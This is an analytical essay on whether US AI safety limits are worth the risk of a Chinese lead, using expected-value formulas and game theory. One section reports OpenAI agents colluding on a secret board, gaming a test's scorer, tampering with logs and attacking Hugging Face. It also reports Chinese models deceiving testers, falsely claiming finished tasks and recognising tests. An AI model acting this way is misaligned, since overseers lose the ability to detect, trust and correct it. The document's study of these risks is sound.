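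Someone judging a limit should therefore assume that China won't slow down voluntarily, and use the central estimate from copying alone, which is that China loses 0.3 months for each month America loses. Beijing's reaction would change this estimate much only if it were both likely and strong. Suppose, with invented odds, that Beijing has a one-in-ten chance of matching the American delay in full and a one-in-ten chance of speeding up and gaining 0.2 months for each American month lost. China's average loss is then 0.32 months. If the chance of a speed-up were one in two, with no chance of matching, the average would fall to 0.05. Halving American research compute for a year would then leave a lead of 3.9 months, instead of 4.7 with copying alone. A one-year halt would leave the lead three months shorter than with copying alone, so the risk of a backlash is a much better argument against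 a long halt than against a cap.

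## Asking whether it matters who builds a misaligned AI

A lead in AI is worth having only if the leading country can control what it builds. If nobody can reliably make a very capable AI do what its developers intend, the outcome is much the same whether China or the United States builds it first. This rebuttal denies premise 5, that a Chinese lead is worse than the danger a limit reduces. It also undermines premise 4, because which country came first would decide very little if neither government were in charge afterwards.

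### The suicide race

After the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called the idea a "suicide race". He argues that an AI better than people at thinking in general would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a system goals that match ours, and countries in a race won't have time to find one. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, he says that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas in a suicide race both lose massively if either one finishes.

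Tegmark overstates his case when he says the world's leading experts agree nobody can control such a system. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all. The rebuttal defeats premise 5 completely only if loss of control is nearly certain, because it still matters who wins if the winner has a fair chance of keeping control.

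*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from what supporters of racing already believe, which avoids the dispute among experts. It grants that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be as bad for that country as losing the race.

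They then argue that the same belief makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would copy the leader or attack its data centres before it pulled far ahead, so a decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in ability. In such a jump, methods of control that worked on weaker systems might fail, and researchers would have almost no time to invent new ones. Competition makes this worse by drawing money and people away from work on control.

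The paper's point about severity is hard to dispute, but it overstates its point about likelihood. It says it takes no position on how likely loss of control is, yet it ends that part by calling the probability high. Its argument shows only that loss of control is more likely after a sudden jump than after gradual progress.

Asking whether it matters who builds a misaligned AI works well against Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to give a decisive advantage. It works less well against someone who fears that China will have better drones, because drones don't need superintelligence. Mateusz adds that an AI might be able to destabilise civilisation but not to give any one country lasting dominance. Someone who doubts the decisive advantage therefore still has to worry about misaligned AI, and has less reason to race.

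### What the Hugging Face attack adds

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not know at the time that they were doing so. The attack is evidence about control that doesn't depend on anybody's assumptions. OpenAI asked researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved, but only their behaviour between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

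Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, were communicating without permission. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole security test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and tried to tamper with the logs. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), their secret board held more than 70,000 messages.

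The agents were trying to get a high score, and nothing in this account suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. Rendall and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning uses rewards as a stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Chinese labs train their models with the same method, so there is no reason to expect them to avoid the problem.

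The attack shows that a rich and experienced lab can fail to notice for days what its own agents are doing. It doesn't prove that anyone would lose control of a superintelligence, since people could still shut these agents down. The researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, another investigator, Ajeya Cotra, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." This was her personal view, but she had seen more of the evidence than almost anyone outside OpenAI.

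Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at his own company. Models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek have also misbehaved in controlled experiments, where they falsely claimed to have finished tasks, tried to get around restrictions and deceived people, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*.

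Chinese models have also become better at recognising a test, going from almost no ability to near the American level within a few months, according to Vincent Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026). DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test gives its developer false reassurance, whether the developer is Chinese or American.

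### Whether American developers would be safer

Many people who want America to race accept that AI can misbehave, and conclude that the most careful developer should build advanced AI first. Amodei argues that American companies are "carefully preventing" risks that Chinese projects will run. Bauschard accuses him of contradicting himself, because he warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool when he discusses China. That is a little unfair, since Amodei also allows that China could lose control. The weaker part of Amodei's claim is "carefully preventing", which is difficult to reconcile with his own account of the summer's incidents.

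The best comparative evidence is about what companies publish. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a SemiAnalysis review of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had the result available by launch.

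The 3.6 percent figure is less informative than it looks, because SemiAnalysis gave no matching figure for American companies and because the 857 models presumably include many small ones that nobody would expect to be dangerous. A company can also test a model without publishing the results, and DeepSeek says it assesses safety throughout development. A more useful finding is that no major Chinese developer has released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

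American developers are therefore more open, and probably more careful. Their pauses after accidents count in their favour, but the worst known accident was also theirs. Counting accidents can't settle the comparison, because American labs have run more capable agents and outsiders might never hear about a Chinese accident. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, discussed what Beijing would do after a major incident in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The programme's summary suggests that, judging by its conduct over COVID-19, Beijing would shut outsiders out rather than tell them what happened.

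Chinese labs often release open weights, which nobody can withdraw, so faults in their models are also harder to correct. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, points out that the growing popularity of these models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Hall's point is less relevant to accidents during training.

American labs' greater care matters only if alignment is hard but achievable in the time available. If it is easy, Chinese labs will manage it too, and if it is impossible in that time, American labs will also fail. In the cases between, success depends on extra months of testing or a willingness to stop. Those cases may well be the likely ones, but they are also where a safety limit does the most good. Someone who defends American leadership because American labs are careful therefore has a reason to support rules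 that keep them careful.

Racing could also make American labs less careful. Rendall and colleagues expect it to leave less time and fewer resources for alignment research and to encourage secrecy. They quote a 2025 paper warning that fear of falling behind could lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control". Its co-authors include Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both argued years earlier that America must keep ahead of China.

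Aschenbrenner answers that a healthy lead would let America stop and "cash in" some of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes Washington would want to do this, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. He also assumes that China would neither go to war to stop the American project nor refuse the safety regime America offered afterwards. His argument for a lead is reasonable if there is some commitment to use it for safety. Without that commitment, America might build superintelligence first but make it no safer than China would.

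### What American restraint can do about a Chinese system

Anyone who uses the rebuttal to defend a limit on America alone faces the futility argument, because Chinese labs could still build the dangerous system. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone.

However, American labs are ahead, so the first system dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe would probably be theirs. An American limit would apply to that system first, and the delay would be useful if someone learned something during it that made the next system safer.

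The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR says outside researchers would need to find out why a group of agents went wrong. They would have to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. The Hugging Face investigation had three people on site for a total of six days. A limit that slowed training but gave nobody this access would waste much of the time it gained.

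Safety methods can also help if China builds the dangerous system first. Rendall and colleagues favour shared research on alignment because it raises the chance that whoever deploys superintelligence first will know how to align it. Chinese labs could use a published method even if Beijing hadn't agreed to slow down or accepted that its own progress is a problem. An objector could say that methods which make agents more reliable also make them more useful, so publishing them would help China catch up. That is a good reason to choose carefully what to publish, but methods for detecting deception or monitoring agents seem worth publishing.

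A one-sided limit also does more good if it slows the follower. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) cites Matt Sheehan's comparison of the United States and China to a speedboat pulling a water skier, who has to slow down when the boat does. The comparison exaggerates the effect, since Chinese labs would probably keep most of their speed.

The rebuttal best supports limits that both countries adopt, because then neither builds a system it couldn't control. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments would prefer this to racing if each could trust the other to hold back. Neither country would have to give up AI. Tegmark wants America to keep building what he calls "Tool AI" for industry, science and defence, so his argument supports limiting very capable general systems but gives no reason to slow a medical model.

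Among limits on America alone, this rebuttal supports testing and disclosure duties, provided they let outsiders examine training as well as finished models. It gives decent support to a cap on research compute if labs use the time and chips for alignment, and much less if they use them only to serve more customers. It gives little support to a six-month hold on releases, which would do almost nothing about accidents inside the labs. On the central estimates, an open-ended halt would leave about ten months to study existing models. After that, America would have to resume with no lead or stay stopped while China built the system America was worried about.

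## Comparing a China-led transition with the risks of racing

A safety limit may lower the chance that people lose control of AI, and it may also raise the chance that China is ahead when AI transforms the economy and the balance of power. Three numbers are enough for a simple comparison of the two effects. Let p be the chance that people lose control of AI, and q the chance that China leads if they don't. Let v be the value of a China-led outcome, on a scale where an American-led outcome counts as 1 and loss of control as 0. Then:

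**expected value = (1 − p) × (1 − q × (1 − v))**

The first bracket is the chance that people stay in control. The second is the average value of the outcome if they do, which falls below 1 to the extent that a Chinese lead is likely and bad. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Policy | p | q | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.72 + 0.08v |
| Restraint that costs much of the lead | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.27v |
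| Restraint that costs little of the lead | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.765 + 0.135v |

If restraint makes a Chinese lead much more likely, the comparison with racing depends on v, the value of a Chinese lead relative to an American one. Racing is better if a Chinese lead is worth nothing (0.72 against 0.63), restraint is better if it is as good as an American one (0.90 against 0.80), and the two are equal when v is about 0.47. If restraint makes a Chinese lead only slightly more likely, it is better than racing for every v from 0 up, so two people who disagree completely about the Chinese government could still agree on restraint.

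The comparison also shows how much a limit can raise q and still be justified. In the table below, racing has the same p and q as before, and the limit halves p to 0.1. The last column gives the fall in p, in percentage points, that offsets a one-point rise in q when the changes are small.

| v | Highest q at which restraint still wins | Fall in p needed per point of q |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 14 percent | 2.0 |
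| −0.5 | 16 percent | 1.4 |
| 0 | 20 percent | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 31 percent | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 64 percent | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | Any | 0.1 |

A negative v means that a China-led outcome would be worse than losing control of AI, which many people take to mean human extinction. Someone might believe this of a permanent dictatorship that caused suffering on a vast scale. At v = −1, even the restraint that gives up little in the example scores 0.63, against 0.64 for racing. But few people who call a Chinese lead a catastrophe would say extinction was preferable.

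One way to find someone's v is to offer them an imaginary choice between a guaranteed Chinese lead and a gamble that ends in either an American lead or loss of control. If they would take the gamble only when the chance of loss of control was below 30 percent, their v is 0.7. Health economists use the same method, called a standard gamble, to measure how bad people think an illness is.

### When the risk depends on who leads

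The formula applies the same p to both countries, so in the example an American limit also halves the danger in Chinese labs, which favors restraint. The limit might instead lower the risk only if America leads, from 0.2 to 0.1, and leave the risk under a Chinese lead unchanged. If that risk is 0.2, restraint that greatly reduces America's chance of leading is better than racing only if v is above 0.56, rather than 0.47. If it is 0.3, because Chinese labs are less careful, v must be above 0.64. Restraint that only slightly reduces America's chance of leading is still better than racing at any v of 0 or more.

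Some people think Chinese leaders would be quicker than American ones to stop a dangerous system. *China won't win the AI race*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the Communist Party is so preoccupied with keeping power that it would see a very capable AI as something like an invasion. On this view, the worse a person's opinion of the Party's motives, the more they can trust it to stop a rogue AI. The writer also cites Chinese court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI as a sign that Beijing puts other aims ahead of speed. The writer admits a serious weakness in the argument, which is that officials in authoritarian systems may hide a problem because reporting it is dangerous, as at Chernobyl. A Chinese whistleblower who went public would probably be punished.

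This argument affects the comparison less than it seems to. Even if Chinese developers were certain to keep control, the threshold for costly restraint would fall only to 0.45, because the main drawback of that restraint is the political outcome. Preferring a Chinese lead outright also requires a high v. If the risk were 20 percent under American leadership and 5 percent under Chinese leadership, v would have to be above 0.84.

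### Comparisons that others have made

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, but he writes for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He supposes that extinction is 50 percent likely if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent likely if its rival does. If extinction is worth 0, survival under your own country's rule is worth 1, and survival under the rival's rule is worth v, then going first has an expected value of 0.5 and letting the rival go first has an expected value of 0.4v. If the rival is going to rush ahead anyway, restraint is the worse choice unless v is above 1.25, which would mean preferring the rival's rule to your own.

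He also supposes that the risk falls to 10 percent if neither side rushes, with a global order somewhere between the two. If that order is worth the midpoint of 1 and v, going slowly beats rushing ahead alone whenever v is above 0.11. In his example, then, whether China would rush matters more than how bad a Chinese lead would be. Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow down, but he worries about unwisely giving ground to authoritarian governments. He thinks it could sometimes be right to go ahead despite a significant remaining risk of misalignment. Under the formula, too, a high p doesn't justify a limit that lowers p only slightly and raises q a lot.

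*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a game-theory paper from the research organisation RAND, makes a similar assumption about v. In its model, exactly one of two countries develops artificial general intelligence and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a smaller benefit B from adopting the technology afterwards. The ratio of B to A is roughly v as a self-interested government would see it. Because B is always positive, the model rules out the possibility that coming second is worse than having no AI at all. Aschenbrenner would reject that assumption. It is reasonable for most technologies, but it is one of the main points in dispute in this debate.

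An older essay, *Regulate or Compete?*, weighs the risks of AI against America's chance of staying ahead and concludes that guardrails are worth having even if they hold back innovation. It argues, among other things, that people overestimate the advantages of autocracy, that China does not put AI leadership above everything else, and that America has strong alliances. These are reasons to expect a low q, but they are weaker evidence about how much guardrails would raise it, which matters more to the comparison.

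None of these writers gives a number for v. Most of the disagreement about it is over how much power a lead would bring, how long that power would last, and what China would do with it.

### How much power a lead would bring

Aschenbrenner makes the most extreme case in *Situational Awareness*, arguing that superintelligence would defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, and millions of tiny drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage missiles before launch. If China had these weapons and America did not, Washington might be unable to refuse Beijing's demands.

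Specialists are less sure. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether such AI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more people. A commenter on the post about China's caution argues that if the leader merely had more factories and better targeting, the loser could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Much therefore depends on whether AI can find and disable nearly every nuclear weapon at once, because a few surviving submarines could deter an attack.

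Amodei uses drones as his example, and Bauschard replies that a better model doesn't build them. A country also needs minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and military units that can get the equipment to the fighting. But China is strong in manufacturing, so a small Chinese lead in models might help its armed forces more than the same lead would help America's.

A lead in AI models would matter soonest in cyberattacks, because software doesn't need a factory. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built something like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been the first to have a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. But defenders can use such a model too. With Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese lead of a few months would therefore endanger American hospitals and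 power companies, but the danger would shrink as defenders got comparable tools. Intruders who broke in during those months might remain in the systems afterward.

Mateusz doubts that even an enormous advantage lets one country impose its will on another. He gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people have stone-age technology and have driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. He admits that the example is imperfect, since modern states have little to gain there. A bigger problem with applying his argument to China is that he asks whether America could dominate others by morally acceptable means, and a more ruthless government might use much harsher ones. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that America could dominate other countries than that China could.

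Taiwan could lose its freedom without any of this. An advantage far too small for China to dominate the world might still let it blockade or invade an island of 23 million people, or keep the American navy away. This is the most convincing part of the grave case because it requires only a partial lead, a specific aim that Beijing already has, and a few years. Even so, if the island's capture were the only harm, v for the world as a whole would be well above 0, although the people of Taiwan would put it much lower.

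### How long that power would last

Dictators have always needed people to enforce their rule, and those people can refuse orders. Aschenbrenner thinks robotic police and soldiers could be programmed to obey one leader perfectly while AI systems checked every citizen for disloyalty, leaving "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions." Anthropic also argues that AI could let dictators rule without human enforcers. It points to Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and to Chinese exports of such technology that help other autocrats.

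Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants to keep the ability to correct mistakes, which he thinks a permanent dictatorship would destroy. He says this argument doesn't rely on American values being better. It is a better argument than one that does, because even someone who admires China's economic record can accept it.

The usual reply is that regimes change. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a forum post, tries to estimate v, and a commenter objects that it treats the Party's present values as permanent. China's leaders have changed their outlook drastically several times in the past century. Aschenbrenner could answer that AI would remove the pressures that used to cause such changes. But some of the largest changes came from inside the Party. Deng Xiaoping's reforms followed Mao's death and needed neither a coup nor a popular revolt. Loyal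 robots could keep the Party in power while its beliefs still changed, unless one leader also used them to bind his successors.

Other countries could also catch up before the leader had finished entrenching itself abroad, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. The Chinese government does not need a lead to repress people at home, since it can already watch its citizens with models that are a few months behind. An American safety limit would do little to change that. Only the additional harm from a Chinese lead should lower v, but people who describe Xinjiang at length often count harms that would occur whichever country led.

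### What China would do with it

Scott Alexander argues, in the Astral Codex Ten post about races, that it would hardly matter who ruled after a true technological explosion, because there would be so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over shares. He says Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps out of fear of a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with such technology. In his view, the ruler would only need to be decent enough not to enjoy hurting people, a standard he thinks Xi meets. He concludes that replacing American decision-making with Chinese decision-making is not important enough to "trade off against the chance we survive at all," which puts v close to 1.

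His argument covers only the extreme case. AI might be strong enough to keep a government in power for decades without making everyone rich, and during that time his reasons for optimism would not apply. Fear of revolt may not be the only reason for the camps, either. A government that values uniformity for its own sake would have reason to keep enforcing it even when its power was secure.

The post on a Party-dominated future tentatively expects the average person's welfare to be fairly high, but argues that such a future would miss most of what is possible. It suggests that a secure government might allow more protest and dissent, since it could stop violence without policing thought, although entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed. AI might also help central planners avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. However, the post argues that moral progress has depended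 on open argument and that liberal societies are better at taking strange new ideas seriously. It attributes China's shortcomings here to its system of government, not to Chinese values, because Taiwan shares much of China's culture and does well on these measures.

On this view, v depends heavily on what a person values. Someone concerned with whether people now alive will be healthy and comfortable could set it at 0.8, while someone concerned with what civilisation might become over millions of years could set it near 0. But even if an excellent future is far better than a good one, v need not be tiny, because American leadership doesn't guarantee the excellent one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an excellent future is worth 100 times a good one, that America has a 10 percent chance of reaching it and China a 1 percent chance, and that each otherwise reaches a good one. The American-led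 outcome is then worth 10.9 on average and the Chinese-led one 2.0, so v, the ratio of the second to the first, is about 0.18.

Others expect China to share the gains more widely. A commenter in the forum debate *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* thinks AI built under the Party would be more likely to lead to an equal distribution of wealth. Someone replying to the post on a Party-dominated future points out that the Party is at least nominally communist. The post's writer answers that a state may stop looking after people who are no longer economically useful unless they have political power, and Chinese citizens have much less of it. Chinese leaders plainly want prosperity and human survival, which makes the most horrifying outcomes less likely, but this is weaker evidence of how they would treat people who opposed them.

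### What the American-led outcome is worth

Setting the American-led outcome at 1 doesn't mean that it would be good. Mateusz warns that a race could concentrate power in a small group, such as the American government and the people who build its AI, and so erode the democracy the race was meant to protect. One commenter on the post about China's caution says that a president who controlled such a system might use it to stay in power, just as a Chinese leader might. Another concedes that an obedient Chinese superintelligence may be no worse than one nationalised by the current American administration, but expects the next administration to be less bad.

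America's advantage is that its voters can replace a leader they dislike, unless the leader uses AI to prevent it. The risk of an American dictatorship raises v, but only slightly unless the risk is large. Suppose a free outcome is worth 1 and an entrenched dictatorship in either country is worth 0.3. If a Chinese lead always ended in dictatorship and an American lead did so one time in five, the American-led outcome would be worth 0.86 on average, and v would rise from 0.3 to 0.35. If the American chance were one in two, v would be 0.46, almost high enough to favor the costly restraint in the example.

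### War and misuse

Racing could lead to war as well as to loss of control of AI. A government that fears its rival could gain permanent dominance may attack first, even if it thinks it will probably win the race, because a war now might look safer than a small chance of permanent subjection. The more decisive a government expects superintelligence to be, the stronger this motive becomes. A government that believes Aschenbrenner's claim that such a system could disarm a nuclear power has a reason to act before its rival has superintelligence.

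The Cairo Review suggests that uncertainty about who is ahead could lead either country to consider cyberattacks or military strikes on the data centres that train the best models. A 2025 FP Analytics report cited by Bauschard says Beijing might move against Taiwan, and might also attack American interests or disrupt American AI work. Bauschard thinks China could see an overwhelming American lead as a "closing window" to act before the advantage became permanent.

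Governments may also hold back from a preventive attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that make such a war more or less likely. A related summary, RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, explains that leaders who don't know what AI will bring may fear the worst and strike, or may refuse to risk a terrible war over a distant and unclear danger. Restraint seems more likely for now, since nobody can point to a date by which China must act, but it would become less likely if a lab announced that it was about to build superintelligence.

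Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence through "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any country that tried to gain AI dominance alone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the plan and its comparison with nuclear deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to keeping order through threats of preventive war and favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. If sabotage worked reliably, neither country could win a decisive lead, so the most dangerous kind of Chinese lead would be much less likely. But a threat to attack another nuclear power's laboratories could also start the war it was meant to prevent.

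The comparison can also include war. Suppose war is as bad as losing control, and is 5 percent likely under racing and 2 percent under restraint. The threshold for costly restraint then falls from 0.47 to about 0.35. If war is half as bad as losing control, the threshold is 0.41. If war is equally likely under both policies, the threshold doesn't change.

The last case is the best starting point because a safety limit could raise or lower the risk of war. A slower American advance might make Beijing less afraid of being dominated. But if the limit let China catch up, Beijing might see a temporary opportunity to take Taiwan, as Prasad and Welch argue. The post on a Party-dominated future calls the relationship between the size of a lead and the risk of war "murky", since a country far behind might give up or become desperate. Anyone who defends a particular limit on the grounds that it would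 lower the risk of war should explain which of these effects would be stronger in that case.

Misuse is easier to connect to racing. Anthropic says that labs in a neck-and-neck race would feel pressure to release models without prudent tests. It also cites an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The comparison may understate the danger from open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards completely. If China led and kept releasing its best models openly, criminals and terrorists would have the world's most capable AI, which lowers v. But China might well keep its best models closed if it led, and Anthropic itself says that Chinese labs seem to be moving in that direction.

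RAND (2026) argues that AI's value to a country depends on how much of the benefit is left after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. This applies whether America or China leads. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that America should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning, build resilience and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. This strategy raises v, because a well-defended country has less to lose if its rival gets ahead. It also works whether or not a safety limit is in force.

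### Common errors in the comparison

A fair comparison assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes for each country. People often compare the worst Chinese case, in which China uses AI for permanent surveillance and conquest, with the best American one, in which America uses it to cure diseases. Critics of racing sometimes make the opposite error, comparing an American system that escapes control with a Chinese one that obeys its makers and shares out the wealth. One sign of either error is that the writer discusses misalignment for only one of the countries.

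A second error is to count v but ignore the change in q. Bessent's warning that nothing would matter if China won the AI race implies that v is about 0. Even if he is right, a legislator can't judge a particular bill without an estimate of how much it would raise the chance of China winning. A testing and disclosure law shortens a seven-month lead by about a day. Suppose, generously, that this raises q by 0.1 percentage points. With v at 0, the law is worth passing if it lowers the chance of losing control by 0.09 percentage points, or about one in 1,100. Even with v at −1, a reduction of 0.2 points, or one in 500, is enough.

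Halving research compute for a year is a harder case. If it raised q from 10 percent to 15, it would be worthwhile at v = 0 only if it also lowered p from 20 percent to about 15. At v = −1, it would have to lower p to less than 9 percent. Whether a limit of this size is worthwhile therefore depends partly on one's opinion of the Chinese government.

Supporters of limits make a similar mistake when they quote a frightening probability of losing control without saying how much the limit would lower it. A six-month hold on public releases would do almost nothing to prevent accidents inside the labs, so a 20 percent chance of losing control is not by itself a reason to adopt such a hold.

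The most subtle error is to use "China leads" in two senses in one argument. A Chinese model topping the rankings for a few months may be fairly likely, but v is then close to 1. If China gains lasting military dominance, v may be near 0, but that is much less likely. Someone who takes the probability from the first sense and the severity from the second will greatly exaggerate the harm a limit would do. To avoid this, they can write down one description of a Chinese lead, including its size and duration, and estimate both q and v from that.

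## Deciding whether the two countries have reason to hold back together

Each government decides partly by guessing what the other will do, but Bessent's "China won't pause" treats China's choice as already made. In the terms of game theory, the usual tool for analyzing such decisions, the China objection assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

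### One payoff table, three games

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while its rival races. Catastrophe is worth 0 to both. We can account for the danger by multiplying the points for each outcome in which either country races by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

| Points for one country | No risk | Risk 0.3 with one racer, 0.5 with two | Risk 0.3 with one racer, 0.7 with two |
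|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Best choice if the rival holds back** | Race | Hold back | Hold back |
| **Best choice if the rival races** | Race | Race | Hold back |

With no risk, racing beats holding back by one point whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the game Bessent has in mind.

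In the middle column, racing alone is worth only 2.8, so a country that expects restraint prefers to hold back too. If it expects its rival to race, it still prefers to race, because racing is then worth 1 and holding back 0.7. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because both countries want the same outcome and only doubt about the other prevents it. In the last column, a country should hold back even if its rival doesn't, because a second racer adds so much danger that falling behind is better.

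The countries' ambitions are the same in all three columns, and only the risk differs. The game the two governments think they are playing therefore depends on their beliefs about the risk.

With these payoffs, each country does best to hold back if the other does, provided that racing alone carries more than a 25 percent risk of catastrophe. That threshold is high, but it assumes that catastrophe is only one point worse than losing. Scoring catastrophe at −10 would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, while scoring racing alone at 10 instead of 4 would raise it to 70 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table to show that the case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma. It warns readers not to put much weight on its numbers beyond their order, but the size of the payoffs also matters once risk is included.

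Some beliefs about risk produce a fourth game, chicken. For example, if both countries put the risk at 0.1 with one racer and 0.6 with two, each wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. The country that first convinces the other it won't stop racing then has the advantage.

The two governments may also believe that different columns describe their situation. If Washington believes the middle column does and Beijing sees no risk, Beijing will race, and America's best reply is to race too. In that case the objection is correct, even though America would prefer mutual restraint. Chinese officials do write about losing control of AI, but few of their decisions so far show that they would give up speed to avoid it.

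*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the prisoner's dilemma by a different route. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. The formula has no term for catastrophe because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a prospective one. The conclusion that competition forces countries to take too much risk depends on this omission, since the paper describes governments that ignore the danger of catastrophe without explaining why they must.

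### Trust and the security dilemma

In the assurance problem, the right choice depends on how likely the other country is to hold back. With the middle column's numbers, holding back is better if that chance is above 60 percent. If the risk were 0.4 with one racer and 0.6 with two, the threshold would be 25 percent. The more dangerous both governments think racing is, the less sure each needs to be that the other will hold back.

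Defensive steps can destroy that trust. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 70 percent chance that America will hold back, so it plans to do the same. Washington then tightens its chip controls, purely to protect its lead, and Beijing lowers its estimate to 50 percent. Racing is now Beijing's better choice, with an expected 1.9 points against 1.85 for holding back. If Beijing races, Washington will take it as proof that China was always going to, though neither country's goals have changed. This is the security dilemma, in which one country's attempts to make itself safer look like threats to another, whose response leaves both less safe.

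AI is prone to the problem because a model that finds software flaws can be used to repair or exploit them, and outsiders can't easily tell which its owner intends. *Against racing to AGI* argues that one of the main drawbacks of racing is that it makes opponents more likely to race. Mateusz gives the example of the space race, in which each superpower kept trying to outdo the other's last achievement to prove that its programme was ahead. He adds that if neither country could gain a decisive advantage, the AI race might end in a stand-off like the nuclear one, possibly with proxy wars.

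Amodei's plan is to widen America's lead with export controls and then slow down, but the controls also make Beijing less likely to believe that America will slow down. The plan can still work if the lead alone gives America enough time to slow down, so that it doesn't have to rely on Beijing's trust.

The security dilemma explains the rivalry only if both governments would prefer mutual restraint to winning. If Beijing would rather race alone than hold back together, America would lose time and gain nothing by reassuring it. The evidence about Beijing's aims is too mixed to rule out either possibility.

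### What the formal models prove

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity, which is 0 if it doesn't mind a rival succeeding and 1 if that would be as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore 1 minus v, the value of a China-led outcome in the earlier comparison.

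The table applies their formulas to a case where cutting corners matters as much as skill, so if the most skilled team took every precaution, the least skilled team could tie with it by taking none.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's skill, even their own | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
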